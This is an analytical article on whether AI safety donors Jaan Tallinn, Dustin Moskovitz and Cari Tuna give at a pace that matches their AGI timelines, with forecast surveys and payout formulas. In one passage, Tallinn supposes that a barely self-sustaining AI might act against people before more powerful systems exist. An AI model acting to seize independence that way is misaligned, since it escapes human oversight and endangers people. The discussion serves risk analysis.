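# Do AI safety megadonors give at the pace their AGI timelines imply?

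## The donors, their fortunes and what is being compared

A few very rich people fund much of the world's work on AI safety, the research and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of them think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the work that people do, may arrive soon. The date matters to safety donors because they expect the gravest dangers to come with AGI, and research on controlling such systems is most useful before anyone builds them.

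Large fortunes usually take decades to give away. Suppose a donor expects AGI within ten years and plans to give her money away in equal yearly amounts over forty years. After ten years, she will have given away a quarter of it. The rest, plus any investment earnings, will be left to give after the event she hoped to influence. She may have a good reason for this, or she may never have compared her forecast with her giving plan.

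The comparison matters most for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, and for the American couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Both households invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, born in 1972, first made money as a programmer, writing the file-sharing network Kazaa and then Skype, the internet telephone service that eBay bought in 2005, with two friends. He invested the proceeds in start-ups, including DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google later acquired, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Accounts differ on how he came to worry about AI. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn 2020) traces the worry to his experience as a DeepMind investor. *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, a CzechCrunch profile from November 2026, dates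 it to around 2008, two years before DeepMind existed. The earlier date fits better with Tallinn's explanation, quoted in the same profile, that he invests in AI companies so that he can be present and talk to the people there.

His behaviour in the Anthropic deal is consistent with this. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, to seek rival offers from venture capital firms before they closed the round, because he wanted his money to replace another investor's rather than add to the total and speed up AI development. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that he did not expect the investment to be profitable.

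Tallinn co-founded two organisations that study catastrophic risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He makes grants mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocates money by combining the judgements of several evaluators. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists him as the Funder of that year's round. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports that recipients over the years include METR and Epoch AI, two groups that track what AI systems can do.

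Tallinn's fortune is about $20 billion, most of it in Anthropic shares. CzechCrunch cites a Forbes estimate of just over that sum, while Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) gives about 15.5 billion euros and notes that estimates of the Anthropic stake alone differ by billions. The shares are under a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing during which earlier shareholders may not sell. Ámbito reports that the restrictions last up to a year for some large holders. Most of the wealth is also recent. Kahn's 2020 article gives an estimate of $900 million for 2019, so a yearly gift that was once a noticeable share of Tallinn's fortune could now be a negligible one, even if the amount has not changed.

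### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook with his roommate Mark Zuckerberg in 2004 and the work-management software company Asana in 2008. Tuna was a reporter at The Wall Street Journal when they met in 2009. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, without the usual grantmaking staff. According to Observer, they joined the charity evaluator GiveWell in a research project to find giving opportunities that others had overlooked. That project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, split from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Good Ventures holds and pays out the money, while Coefficient does the research and recommends the grants.

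They began funding AI safety in 2015, always alongside other causes such as global health, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI in its early days, fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial, and later was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. These details come from a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* on the day of Anthropic's listing.

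Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* put the couple's wealth in late 2025 at roughly $20 billion, half of it personal and half already in the foundation. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale, and by the time of the listing the stake was worth billions. Their spokesman declined to tell the Times which nonprofit holds it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the foundation's $10 billion includes the stake or whether the stake is additional charitable money.

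### Timelines, horizons and the places where money waits

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is most useful as a set of probabilities by date, such as a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2055. A donor who names only one year, such as 2036, might be nearly certain of that year or might think there is an even chance of AGI by then, and the two beliefs call for different giving plans. At even odds, there is a 50% chance that AGI comes after 2036 or never, so money kept for later years has a fair chance of being spent in time.

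A donor's timeline also depends on how they define AGI. If one donor means AI that can do most office work and another means AI that beats the best human experts at everything, they may name years a decade apart while expecting the same progress in AI. A stated timeline, meaning one the donor has given in public on a known date, is hard to use without the donor's own definition.

The giving horizon is the period over which a donor plans to give the money away. Many donors never name one. Coacci writes that Moskovitz and Tuna aim to give as much as they can as quickly as they can, but that aim sets no date. A donor who intends to use up the capital by some date is planning a spend-down. The alternative is to preserve the capital and make grants from what it earns, which can go on forever. The usual example of a spend-down is Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops and gave away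 his entire fortune, more than $8 billion, while he was alive. A spend-down can also be slow, like that of the imaginary donor with the forty-year plan.

Donors' money often goes to a private foundation or a donor-advised fund before it reaches researchers. A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that receives the donor's gift and later makes grants on the donor's advice. In both cases, the donor has legally given the money away before any of it has paid for work.

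A foundation can also give to a donor-advised fund. The foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, reported $126 million in grants for 2024, but Observer found that roughly two thirds of this went to a donor-advised fund whose public filings do not reveal the final recipients. The total therefore doesn't show how much reached working charities. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports a total for "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches an organisation doing the work, and lists overhead separately. This count is more useful for a comparison with AGI timelines because money still held in a foundation cannot pay for anyone's work.

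### What the Giving Pledge asks

The best-known promise among rich donors is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Melinda French Gates and Bill Gates founded in 2010. It is open to people who have at least a billion dollars, or would if they had not given so much away. They promise to give the majority of their wealth to charitable causes, which the press usually reports as at least half. More than 250 people have joined. Moskovitz and Tuna signed in the first year, when both were in their twenties. Tallinn apparently has not signed, since The Giving Pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) does not list Estonia among the signatories' countries.

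The Giving Pledge's terms are deliberately loose. An older edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions* called the pledge "a moral commitment – not a legally binding one". The 2026 edition omits that sentence, but nothing in it makes the promise enforceable, and the organisation still disclaims any oversight role. Coacci notes that not all signatories have followed through.

Signatories may give during their lifetimes or in their wills. The Pledge gives the example of Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, whose pledge is being fulfilled through his estate. Gifts to a signatory's own foundation or to donor-advised funds count, but political donations do not, including any money spent on electing candidates who want to regulate AI.

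The Pledge doesn't require any particular speed, and signatories "give at their own pace". For someone who signs at 25, as Tuna did, a promise to give in life or by will can take sixty years or more to fulfil. A signatory who expects AGI in 2035 could keep the Pledge by leaving everything to charity in a will that takes effect in 2070. Signing is therefore almost no evidence of when a donor will give the money away, though it is good evidence that they intend to.

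### Timing, danger and amount

Discussions of these donors tend to conflate when they think AGI will come, how dangerous they think it is, and how much they have promised to give. Only their belief about timing is directly relevant to the pace of their giving.

Tallinn's most widely repeated number is a risk estimate that can be mistaken for a timeline. In 2020 he told CNBC that humanity had a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century, an estimate that drew on the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* and other profiles repeated it when Anthropic went public. The estimate covers a whole century and is not limited to AI, so readers can't infer from it whether he expected AGI in 2030 or in 2090. Moskovitz's statement to the Times that "A.I. is moving too fast" sounds closer to a forecast, but it doesn't include a date either. He is comparing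 the speed of AI development with society's ability to keep it under control.

How dangerous a donor thinks AGI will be helps determine whether she should fund AI safety at all, and how much of her fortune should go there instead of to malaria nets or vaccines. The pressure to give quickly comes from believing that AGI is both dangerous and near. Someone who expects dangerous AGI in eighty years has a reason to fund safety work but little reason to hurry, and someone who expects harmless AGI in five years has no safety reason to hurry either. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna all take the danger seriously, so how quickly they give should depend on when they expect AGI to arrive.

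Promises about amount are easier to mistake for evidence of urgency, because they often cover specific years. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed to a minimum amount of giving each year from 2020 to 2024, tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. This was a much firmer promise than the Giving Pledge, since anyone could check every spring whether he had kept it. But the five years were the term of the promise, not a forecast that AGI would come in 2024, and when it ended Tallinn wrote that his philanthropy would of course continue. The yearly minimum also didn't show what share of his wealth he was giving, since the same sum is a much larger share of a $100 million fortune than of a $20 billion one.

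### Four steps

The judgement itself has four steps, and most of the difficulty is in the last.

1. Fix the timeline. This means finding what the donor has said in public about when AGI will come, with the date of the statement, the definition behind it and probabilities if there are any. People change their minds on this subject, so a remark from 2015 is weak evidence about giving in 2026.

2. Measure the pace, which is a year's giving divided by the wealth it comes from. Both halves involve choices. For Moskovitz and Tuna, wealth could mean their personal fortune or could include the foundation's assets, and for Tallinn it could include or leave out shares that he may not yet sell. Giving could mean money that enters a foundation or money that leaves it.

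3. Compare the two, by setting the years the money would last at that pace beside the years the donor expects to have before AGI. Donors with similar beliefs make a useful check, which is why Anthropic's founders and the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, belong in the comparison.

4. Explain what is left over. A gap does not prove that a donor is insincere. The shares may be unsaleable, there may be too few organisations able to use more money well, or the donor may think that money will still do good after AGI arrives. A close match proves less than it seems to as well. Feeney gave away everything he had within his lifetime, and nobody suggests that he did it because of AGI.

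## Finding out when a donor expects AGI

Donors rarely publish a forecast. Their views on AGI appear in interviews, signed letters, conference talks and emails that later become public, often as a sentence or two in the middle of something else. A useful record includes the exact words, the date, the definition and any probability.

Qualifiers such as "at least" matter, because a donor who says "at least 10% by 2031" may privately think the chance is 40%. It also helps to note how the words became public, since a recording is better evidence than a paraphrase, and a translated summary of a newspaper profile is worse than either.

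The next step is to classify the remark. Only a forecast, which is about when AGI will arrive, gives a timeline directly. The remark may instead be a risk estimate, which is about how likely a disaster is; a call for a government or company to do something; or an endorsement, such as a signature on a letter that somebody else wrote.

A risk estimate does depend partly on timing, since AI can't cause a disaster by 2100 unless AI of that power exists by 2100:

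chance of an AGI disaster by 2100 = chance of AGI by 2100 × chance that AGI, if it comes by then, causes a disaster by then

Suppose a donor puts the left side at about 10%. She may think that AGI this century is 90% likely and would end in disaster 11% of the time, or that it is only 11% likely but would end in disaster 90% of the time. These beliefs suggest very different timelines. The estimate does imply that she thinks AGI by 2100 is at least 10% likely, since an AGI disaster requires AGI, but that is of little use in judging how much she should have given away by 2026.

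Calls for action and endorsements are even weaker evidence of when a donor expects AGI. A donor who wants AI companies to stop work probably doesn't think the danger is a lifetime away, but she might want them to stop now because she thinks good rules will take thirty years to write.

### Tallinn's one dated forecast

Tallinn's earliest known estimates of when AGI would arrive come from an argument about whether AI safety research was premature. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who later led Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic a decade later. They discussed the Singularity Institute, a small group associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that worked on making future AI safe. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful safety work so far in advance, and compared trying to designing Facebook before the internet was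 in use.

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited paraphrase of the call and the emails that followed. On the call, Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". He later also gave a double-digit probability of a "hard takeoff" this century, meaning a jump to very powerful AI too sudden for people to react to. The first is a risk estimate with no date, and the only date given for the second is the end of the century.

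The emails are more useful because they include a forecast with an event, a date and a probability. In June, Karnofsky wrote that it is probably a waste of time to develop knowledge that won't be useful until "very very far in the future". Tallinn asked him to put a number on "far" and gave his own estimate, "at least 10% of probability" that someone would create AGI within the next two decades, or by about 2031.

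Tallinn was less clear about what he meant by AGI. Earlier in the same email, he agreed to discuss a system that could do every intellectual task, including programming itself, better than the best human teams. A few paragraphs later, he described AGI as "by definition" at or above the human level. This is a much lower bar, and he didn't say which one his 10% referred to. If he meant the higher bar, his probability for ordinary human-level AI by 2031 must have been at least 10%, and probably higher.

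We also can't infer much from a 10% floor about when he thought AGI would become more likely than not. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, 10% over twenty years would mean about half a percent a year, and the even-odds date would fall around 2140. Tallinn's own even-odds date was presumably a good deal earlier, because he said "at least" and because the yearly chance should rise as the research advances, but we can't work it out from the email. A donor can be in a hurry while thinking that AGI will probably come late, and Tallinn's argument didn't depend on an early date. He argued that AGI would be irreversible and enormous, so even a 10% chance of it within twenty years was too high to sit and wait.

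Karnofsky replied that the estimate didn't sound unreasonable and that by "far" he had meant distant in technology more than in years. So the two men roughly agreed about the date but disagreed about whether research done in 2011 would still matter by then.

Tallinn added that he would update the number as knowledge of brains and AI improved. He made the forecast fifteen years ago, before modern language models existed, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks in 2026. It is also the less famous part of the exchange. *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, a summary of a 2026 Wall Street Journal profile by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, quotes the double-digit chance of dying and calls it the gloomy prediction for which he is now known, but doesn't mention the email with the date.

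### What Tallinn has said since

Tallinn is known to have come closest to connecting his timeline with his giving in 2018, when he spoke in San Francisco at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. Asked about the previous eight years, he said that work on AI safety was making great progress, but "against an unknown deadline". Later he explained, half-jokingly by his own account, why he had begun to increase his donations the year before. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make money worthless. He therefore saw no point in having as much money as possible when that happened, and said he needed to look at how much time he had left to spend it.

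The comparison between timelines and giving depends on this reasoning, which Tallinn set out himself, but he didn't give a date. "Unknown deadline" is a fair description of a wide spread of probabilities. He said in the same conversation that he had grown less certain over the years about how AI might go wrong, because more people had made plausible arguments. A reader can conclude only that in 2018 he thought human-level AI might well arrive while he still had money to give.

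The one-in-six risk that Tallinn borrowed from Toby Ord in 2020 includes dangers other than AI, so it doesn't even set a minimum probability for AGI. Ord has also given a timeline, which nobody could have worked out from that risk. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he meant systems that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. He added that he couldn't rule out such systems within nine months.

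Two open letters followed, both started by the Future of Life Institute. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems, and the 2025 statement called for wide agreement from scientists and the public before anyone rushes to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Since Tallinn co-founded the institute, these letters are better evidence of his views than his signature on a stranger's letter would be, but they are calls for action rather than forecasts. Tallinn told Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that the organisers of the 2023 letter chose a short fixed period partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without government intervention. The six months therefore may not show how little time they thought was left.

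That conversation came out in May 2026, according to the listing for Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026). Hsu opened by asking where things stood, and Tallinn first cautioned that "nobody knows" how the future will unfold. He then said he worries most about the arrival of what he calls self-sustaining AI, which no longer needs people because it can build its own infrastructure and improve itself.

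Self-sustaining AI is a different milestone from AGI. An AI that does every office job could still depend on human electricians and chip factories. Self-sustaining AI might also come before full superintelligence, since Tallinn warned that a system only just able to sustain itself could have an incentive to act before anything more powerful existed. So if he names a year for self-sustaining AI, it won't necessarily be the year he expects AGI.

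His tone in the interview suggests he thinks time is short. He told Hsu that AI progress keeps strengthening the arguments for worry, and he complained that most of the world doesn't see that other players are about to decide its "immediate future". He probably hasn't become less worried about 2031 than he was in 2011, but he didn't give a new number in the interview to replace the old one.

It is easy to attribute other people's dates to Tallinn by mistake. In a September 2026 statement to the Wall Street Journal, which ERR's *WSJ* reproduces in English, he said that humanity was "racing to build a technology that could end humanity" and urged more people to speak up. That is a warning and a call for action rather than a timeline. The phrase "by the end of the decade" appears in the same article, but it belongs to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. In ERR's longer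 Estonian version, Rauno Miljand, who runs Tallinn's investment firm with him, says that humanity will have bought itself some extra years if Anthropic's value ever falls to zero. Miljand may well know what Tallinn thinks, but he was giving his own view.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Dustin Moskovitz has said more than Tallinn about how soon he expects powerful AI, though he hasn't named a year. His clearest remarks are in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded with the technology writer Ben Thompson on 10 October 2025. Explaining why he had stepped down as Asana's chief executive, he said, "I'm pretty much a short timelines person, so I think these problems are now". He later said more cautiously that his timelines were "inclusive of short timelines" and that this made it worth acting, "but I don't know what's going to happen".

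These two remarks don't mean quite the same thing. A "short timelines person" would normally expect AGI soon, while someone whose timelines include short ones might give AGI soon only a 20% chance, say, and think that is enough to act on. The second remark is probably the safer guide to his view, because he offered it to explain how he reasons. It also resembles Tallinn's argument from 2011.

Moskovitz didn't define "short", but the context suggests that he meant less than ten years. Thompson had criticised the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which he thought made sense only if powerful AI was coming very quickly, and asked what would happen if it took ten, twenty or thirty years. Moskovitz said that his side had been involved in the restrictions and that he expected them to matter, given his short timelines. We can reasonably infer that in late 2025 he saw a substantial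 chance of very powerful AI before about 2035, but we can't infer his median.

The definition is uncertain too. Moskovitz talked mostly about ASI, or artificial superintelligence, which he said people define as AI that works with full autonomy either in one role or in all roles at once. Those thresholds are very different. He doesn't expect a bigger model to become an ASI on its own, because the software built around it also matters, but he thinks current systems are on the path and "we will get there".

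Moskovitz made a dated, easily checked prediction in the Stratechery interview, but it wasn't about AGI. He said that two years from then people would no longer be formatting slide decks by hand.

Moskovitz's decision to leave the top job at a company he had run for thirteen years adds some weight to what he said, because someone who was only repeating his friends' beliefs would be less likely to do that. The evidence is imperfect, since he also said that he found the job exhausting and had never wanted to manage people. But when Thompson asked whether he had left to be more directly involved in AI, Moskovitz said that was probably the main reason.

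He also said that when he first heard about AI risk, in the early 2010s, he dismissed it as science fiction. Around 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he thought such systems couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. He later reviewed those predictions and found that he had been wrong. So it would be unfair to measure his giving in 2016 or 2019 against the timeline he described in 2025. If his giving should have sped up because of AGI, the change ought to appear some time after 2019.

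Moskovitz's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, are less useful for working out when he expects AGI. He writes there about who should fund what and how grants affect reputations, and he credits Karnofsky with a large influence on the couple's giving. His refusal to join the people calling for a pause (he told Thompson he was "not on that letter") doesn't imply long timelines, since he called his timelines short in the same interview.

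Cari Tuna has made no known AGI forecast, with or without a date. Moskovitz often says "we" about their philanthropy, but he said "I" about his timelines, and Tuna may not share them. The couple decide together how fast to give, so the public record includes the timelines of only one of the two people making that decision.

Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna is known to have forecast a date for AGI, and the only such forecast known from Tallinn is from 2011.

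### What the advisers forecast

Moskovitz and Tuna pay people to think about when AGI will arrive, so those people's forecasts can substitute for the donors' own. In 2016 Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, published his judgement that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He used "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AGI would probably do that, but a collection of narrower systems might as well, so transformative AI could arrive before AGI.

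Karnofsky's number is nearly the same as the one Tallinn had sent him five years earlier. Karnofsky based his on conversations with technical advisers, AI experts with ties to the effective altruism community. His estimate was part of Open Philanthropy's case for making AI risk a priority and giving it extra attention from senior staff.

The question came up again in 2018 and early 2019, when Open Philanthropy was planning to expand its grantmaking and had to decide which causes would get most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, considered AI timelines the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect the budget. She compared AI systems with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. When she circulated her report in 2020, her own median was about 2050. Two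 years later she moved it to about 2040.

A ten-year shift in two years is a good reason to date every forecast. Neither Karnofsky's number nor Cotra's can be taken as the view of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at the end of 2026. Karnofsky has left, and ERR describes him as one of the two future Anthropic leaders on the 2011 call. Moskovitz, the donor, was also the organisation's chair when he made his remark about short timelines, not long before the name change. That remark is the closest thing to a recent statement from the organisation's leadership.

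Even a new forecast from Coefficient would be weaker evidence than one from the couple, because clients don't have to agree with the experts they hire. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he used to argue with Open Philanthropy's grantmaking staff and lacked the time to pursue his side properly. In 2019, when Cotra and her colleagues were treating the arrival of transformative AI as an urgent question for budgeting his money, Moskovitz thought that language models were a dead end. He might still have accepted a 10% chance by 2036 through some other kind of AI, but nobody could have guessed his doubts from the advisers' work alone.

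It also matters that Cotra was trying to work out where the money should go. An early date for transformative AI would be a reason to move money from malaria to AI safety, and Open Philanthropy could do that without giving away more each year.

Still, the advisers clearly had influence. Moskovitz wrote on the forum that fourteen years of giving "would have looked very different" without Karnofsky, particularly in fields such as AI that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. So the 2016 forecast is decent evidence of the assumptions behind the couple's early AI grants, much weaker evidence of what either of them believed, and almost no evidence of what Tuna thinks now.

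### A benchmark for donors who give no date

If a donor has no usable timeline, we can borrow the view of people in the same field and ask whether the giving would make sense for someone who held it. A survey from February 2026 suits this purpose. People who lead or shape work on threats to humanity's survival, including AI, answered it before attending the Summit on Existential Security. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

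The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and all of them fell between 2027 and 2045. For an optional question about the year with a 25% chance, the median of the 48 answers was 2030. Someone who held both median views in early 2026 would have seen a one-in-four chance of AGI within about four years and even odds within about seven.

The survey's organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked when this would become feasible, which could be years before employers did it. The definition includes physical jobs such as building and cutting hair, and several respondents said this pushed their dates later. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. A donor who thinks of AGI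 as software that can do office jobs but otherwise agrees with the respondents should therefore expect it slightly earlier than they do.

The survey's main weakness is who took it. People who think AGI is a century away seldom work on preventing AGI disasters, so they don't get invited to such meetings. One critic guessed that those invited represented only about 30% of the thinking even within AI safety. A much larger survey from autumn 2023 shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when full automation would have a 50% chance of having happened, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. That survey is older, and it asked about automating everything instead of 90% of jobs, which pushes the dates later. These two differences seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

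The narrow sample is partly an advantage for estimating when Tallinn or Moskovitz expects AGI. Their circle includes many people like those in the sample, and donors who take AI risk seriously are more likely to share the views of safety leaders than those of the average conference author. This is still an assumption, and it could be wrong for either of them.

The survey's medians also don't show how unsure each person is. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, put a 10% chance on superintelligence by 2027 and another 10% on its arriving after 2195. Someone that unsure has good reasons both to give quickly and to keep some money back, so 2033 works better as a test of a donor's pace than as a deadline. Ord's median of 2038 is useful as a second, later test, though his definition is different. The exact year hardly matters if a donor's pace looks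 too slow for both dates, but if it looks too slow for 2033 and reasonable for 2038, the verdict depends on a belief the donor hasn't disclosed.

The table lists each remark and the strongest conclusion it can fairly support. It includes Moskovitz's comment to The New York Times on the day Anthropic went public, and Karnofsky's forecast, included only as a stand-in for the couple's.

| Donor | Date | Words | Type of statement | Timeline that can fairly be inferred |
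|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | May 2011 | Chance of "dying from an AGI disaster in double digits" | Risk estimate | None |
| Tallinn | June 2011 | "At least 10%" chance of AGI within two decades | Forecast | At least 10% by about 2031, as he saw it in 2011; no median |
| Tallinn | 2018 | Progress "against an unknown deadline" | Remark on timing, without a date | Human-level AI might arrive while he still has money to give |
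| Tallinn | 2020 | One-in-six chance of not surviving the century | Risk estimate, taken from Ord | None |
| Tallinn | 2023 | Six-month pause in frontier AI development | Call for action, through his institute | None |
| Tallinn | 2025 | No rush to superintelligence without wide agreement | Call for action, through his institute | None |
| Tallinn | May 2026 | "Nobody knows" how the future will unfold | Disclaimer about forecasting | No date, though the tone suggests urgency |
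| Tallinn | September 2026 | "Racing to build a technology that could end humanity" | Warning and call for action | None |
| Moskovitz | October 2025 | "Pretty much a short timelines person" | Forecast without a date | Substantial chance of very powerful AI before about 2035; no median |
| Moskovitz | November 2026 | "A.I. is moving too fast" | Comment on the speed of development | None |
| Tuna | No date | No known statement | None | None |
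| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Karnofsky | 2016 | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Adviser's forecast | At least 10% by 2036 as a planning assumption; weak evidence of the couple's own belief |

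## Calculating how fast a fortune is being given away

Suppose a donor has $1 billion and gives away $50 million a year. Her payout rate is her annual giving divided by her wealth, or 5%. Her implied horizon is her wealth divided by her annual giving, or 20 years. This is how long the money would last if she gave the same amount every year and the rest earned nothing.

The 20-year figure assumes she gives the same amount every year. Many donors think in percentages instead. If she gave 5% of what was left each year, her gifts would shrink along with the fortune. She would still have more than a third of it after 20 years and would never give it all away. The implied horizon therefore describes the pace of giving in one year and doesn't predict when the money will run out.

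### Adding investment returns

Money that waits usually earns something. Call the fortune W, the yearly return r and the yearly giving G. In the first year the fortune earns rW and the donor gives away G, so she has to take G − rW out of capital. A smaller capital earns less the next year, so she takes out more, and the decline speeds up. The money runs out after T years:

T = −ln(1 − rW/G) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and rW/G is the share of the first year's giving that earnings cover. At a 3% return, the invented donor's fortune earns $30 million in the first year, which covers 60% of her giving, and the money lasts about 31 years instead of 20. At 4% it lasts about 40 years. At 5% the fortune earns the $50 million she gives away each year, so the capital never falls and the money lasts forever. The same is true of any donor who gives at most rW a year.

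So 5% a year is a natural pace for an institution that means to be permanent, and American law requires most private foundations to distribute about that share of their investments. *Understanding and Benchmarking Foundation Payout* (Renz, 2012) found that 46% of 979 large endowed foundations paid out between 5% and 5.9% from 2007 to 2009. It also cites a 2000 study which concluded that foundations couldn't keep paying out 6% or more without reducing the purchasing power of their investments. Family foundations that planned to close one day paid out much more. A donor who expects AGI soon and gives 5% a year is giving at the same rate as a typical foundation with no plan to close.

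We can also turn the formula round and ask how much a donor must give each year to finish in T years:

G = rW / (1 − e^(−rT))

To spend her whole fortune in seven years while it earns 5% a year, the hypothetical donor must give about $169 million a year, more than three times what she gives now. If the fortune earned nothing, she would need to give $143 million a year, so the other $26 million is needed to spend the investment returns.

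The choice of r matters most for donors who hold shares in AI companies. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) leaves returns out of its model. Dickens said in the comments that he usually assumes 5% a year after inflation, which is too low to change his results much. A reader thought 50% to 100% a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI, given their past returns. Dickens replied that a few very good years are a poor reason to expect more of them.

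If the invented donor's investments returned 50% a year, she would have to give about $430 million a year to finish in seven years. (The formula compounds continuously, so for a return this large r should be ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At 3% or 5%, using the annual return as r makes little difference.) If she kept giving $50 million a year, she would have about $15 billion after seven years. Even with lower returns, a donor can fall far behind a sensible seven-year plan because her shares did well, so she has to redo the calculation every year.

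### When the donor doesn't know the date

A donor who assigns probabilities to a range of AGI dates has no single T to put into the formula, but we can calculate the share of her money she should expect to have left when AGI arrives. We multiply the share that would still be unspent at each possible date by the probability of that date, then add the results.

Say the invented donor gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving at year 4, a 25% chance at year 7 and a 50% chance of arriving some time after year 20. Her median is then about seven years, close to the gap between early 2026 and the 2033 median in the survey of safety leaders. With no growth, she has 80% of her money left at year 4, 65% at year 7 and nothing after year 20:

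0.25 × 80% + 0.25 × 65% + 0.50 × 0% ≈ 36%

The 36% is an average over futures in which the donor has most of the money left and futures in which she has none, and no possible future leaves her with exactly that share. Investment returns make the problem worse, because at a 5% return she still has the full $1 billion whenever AGI arrives.

She could instead aim to finish by her median date, giving $143 million a year for seven years. That cuts the expected share unspent to about 11%. But there is a 50% chance that AGI comes after year 20, and then she would have nothing to give for at least thirteen years, possibly when people best understand what needs funding. Giving everything away tomorrow would cut the expected share unspent to zero, but few people would call that the best plan. Spending everything by the median date is a useful benchmark for judging a donor's pace, but donors have no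 duty to do it.

Dickens, who has his own donor-advised fund to spend, suggests splitting the money between giving schedules when the timeline is uncertain. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, his word for the arrival of transformative AI. If he knew it was five years away, he would give 20% of the original sum each year, and if he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thinks the two dates are equally likely, he puts half the money on each schedule, which means giving 15% of the original sum a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

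The same method works for the invented donor if we treat "after year 20" as year 20. She gives away a quarter of the money evenly over four years, a quarter over seven years and half over twenty years. That means giving about $123 million a year for the first four years, $61 million a year for the next three and $25 million a year for the last thirteen.

| Plan, with no investment growth | Left if AGI comes at year 4 | Left if it comes at year 7 | Left if it comes after year 20 | Expected share unspent |
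|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million a year for 20 years | 80% | 65% | 0% | 36% |
| $143 million a year for 7 years | 43% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Dickens's method | 51% | 33% | 0% | 21% |

Dickens also tried two smooth probability curves with a median of seven years. Both implied giving around 20% of the starting sum in the first year and less over time. This is faster than spreading the sum evenly over seven years, at 14% a year, because the chance of a very early date is a reason to give sooner.

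Other formal models of optimal spending recommend much lower rates. The toy model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* recommends 5% a year for a ten-year timeline. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) rejects the idea that AGI is a deadline for spending. So a payout rate well below 14% shows only that a donor whose median AGI timeline is seven years needs a reason for waiting.

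### What counts as giving

The calculation so far treats G and W as known, but in practice both depend on choices. During the year, the invented donor moves $100 million into her foundation. The foundation promises charities $250 million over five years and pays the first $50 million, of which $10 million goes to AI safety and the rest to global health.

Four different payout rates are accurate for the whole $1 billion, depending on what is counted as giving. The transfer to the foundation gives a rate of 10% and an implied horizon of ten years. The promised grants give 25% and four years. The grants paid give 5% and 20 years, and the grants paid to AI safety alone give 1% and 100 years.

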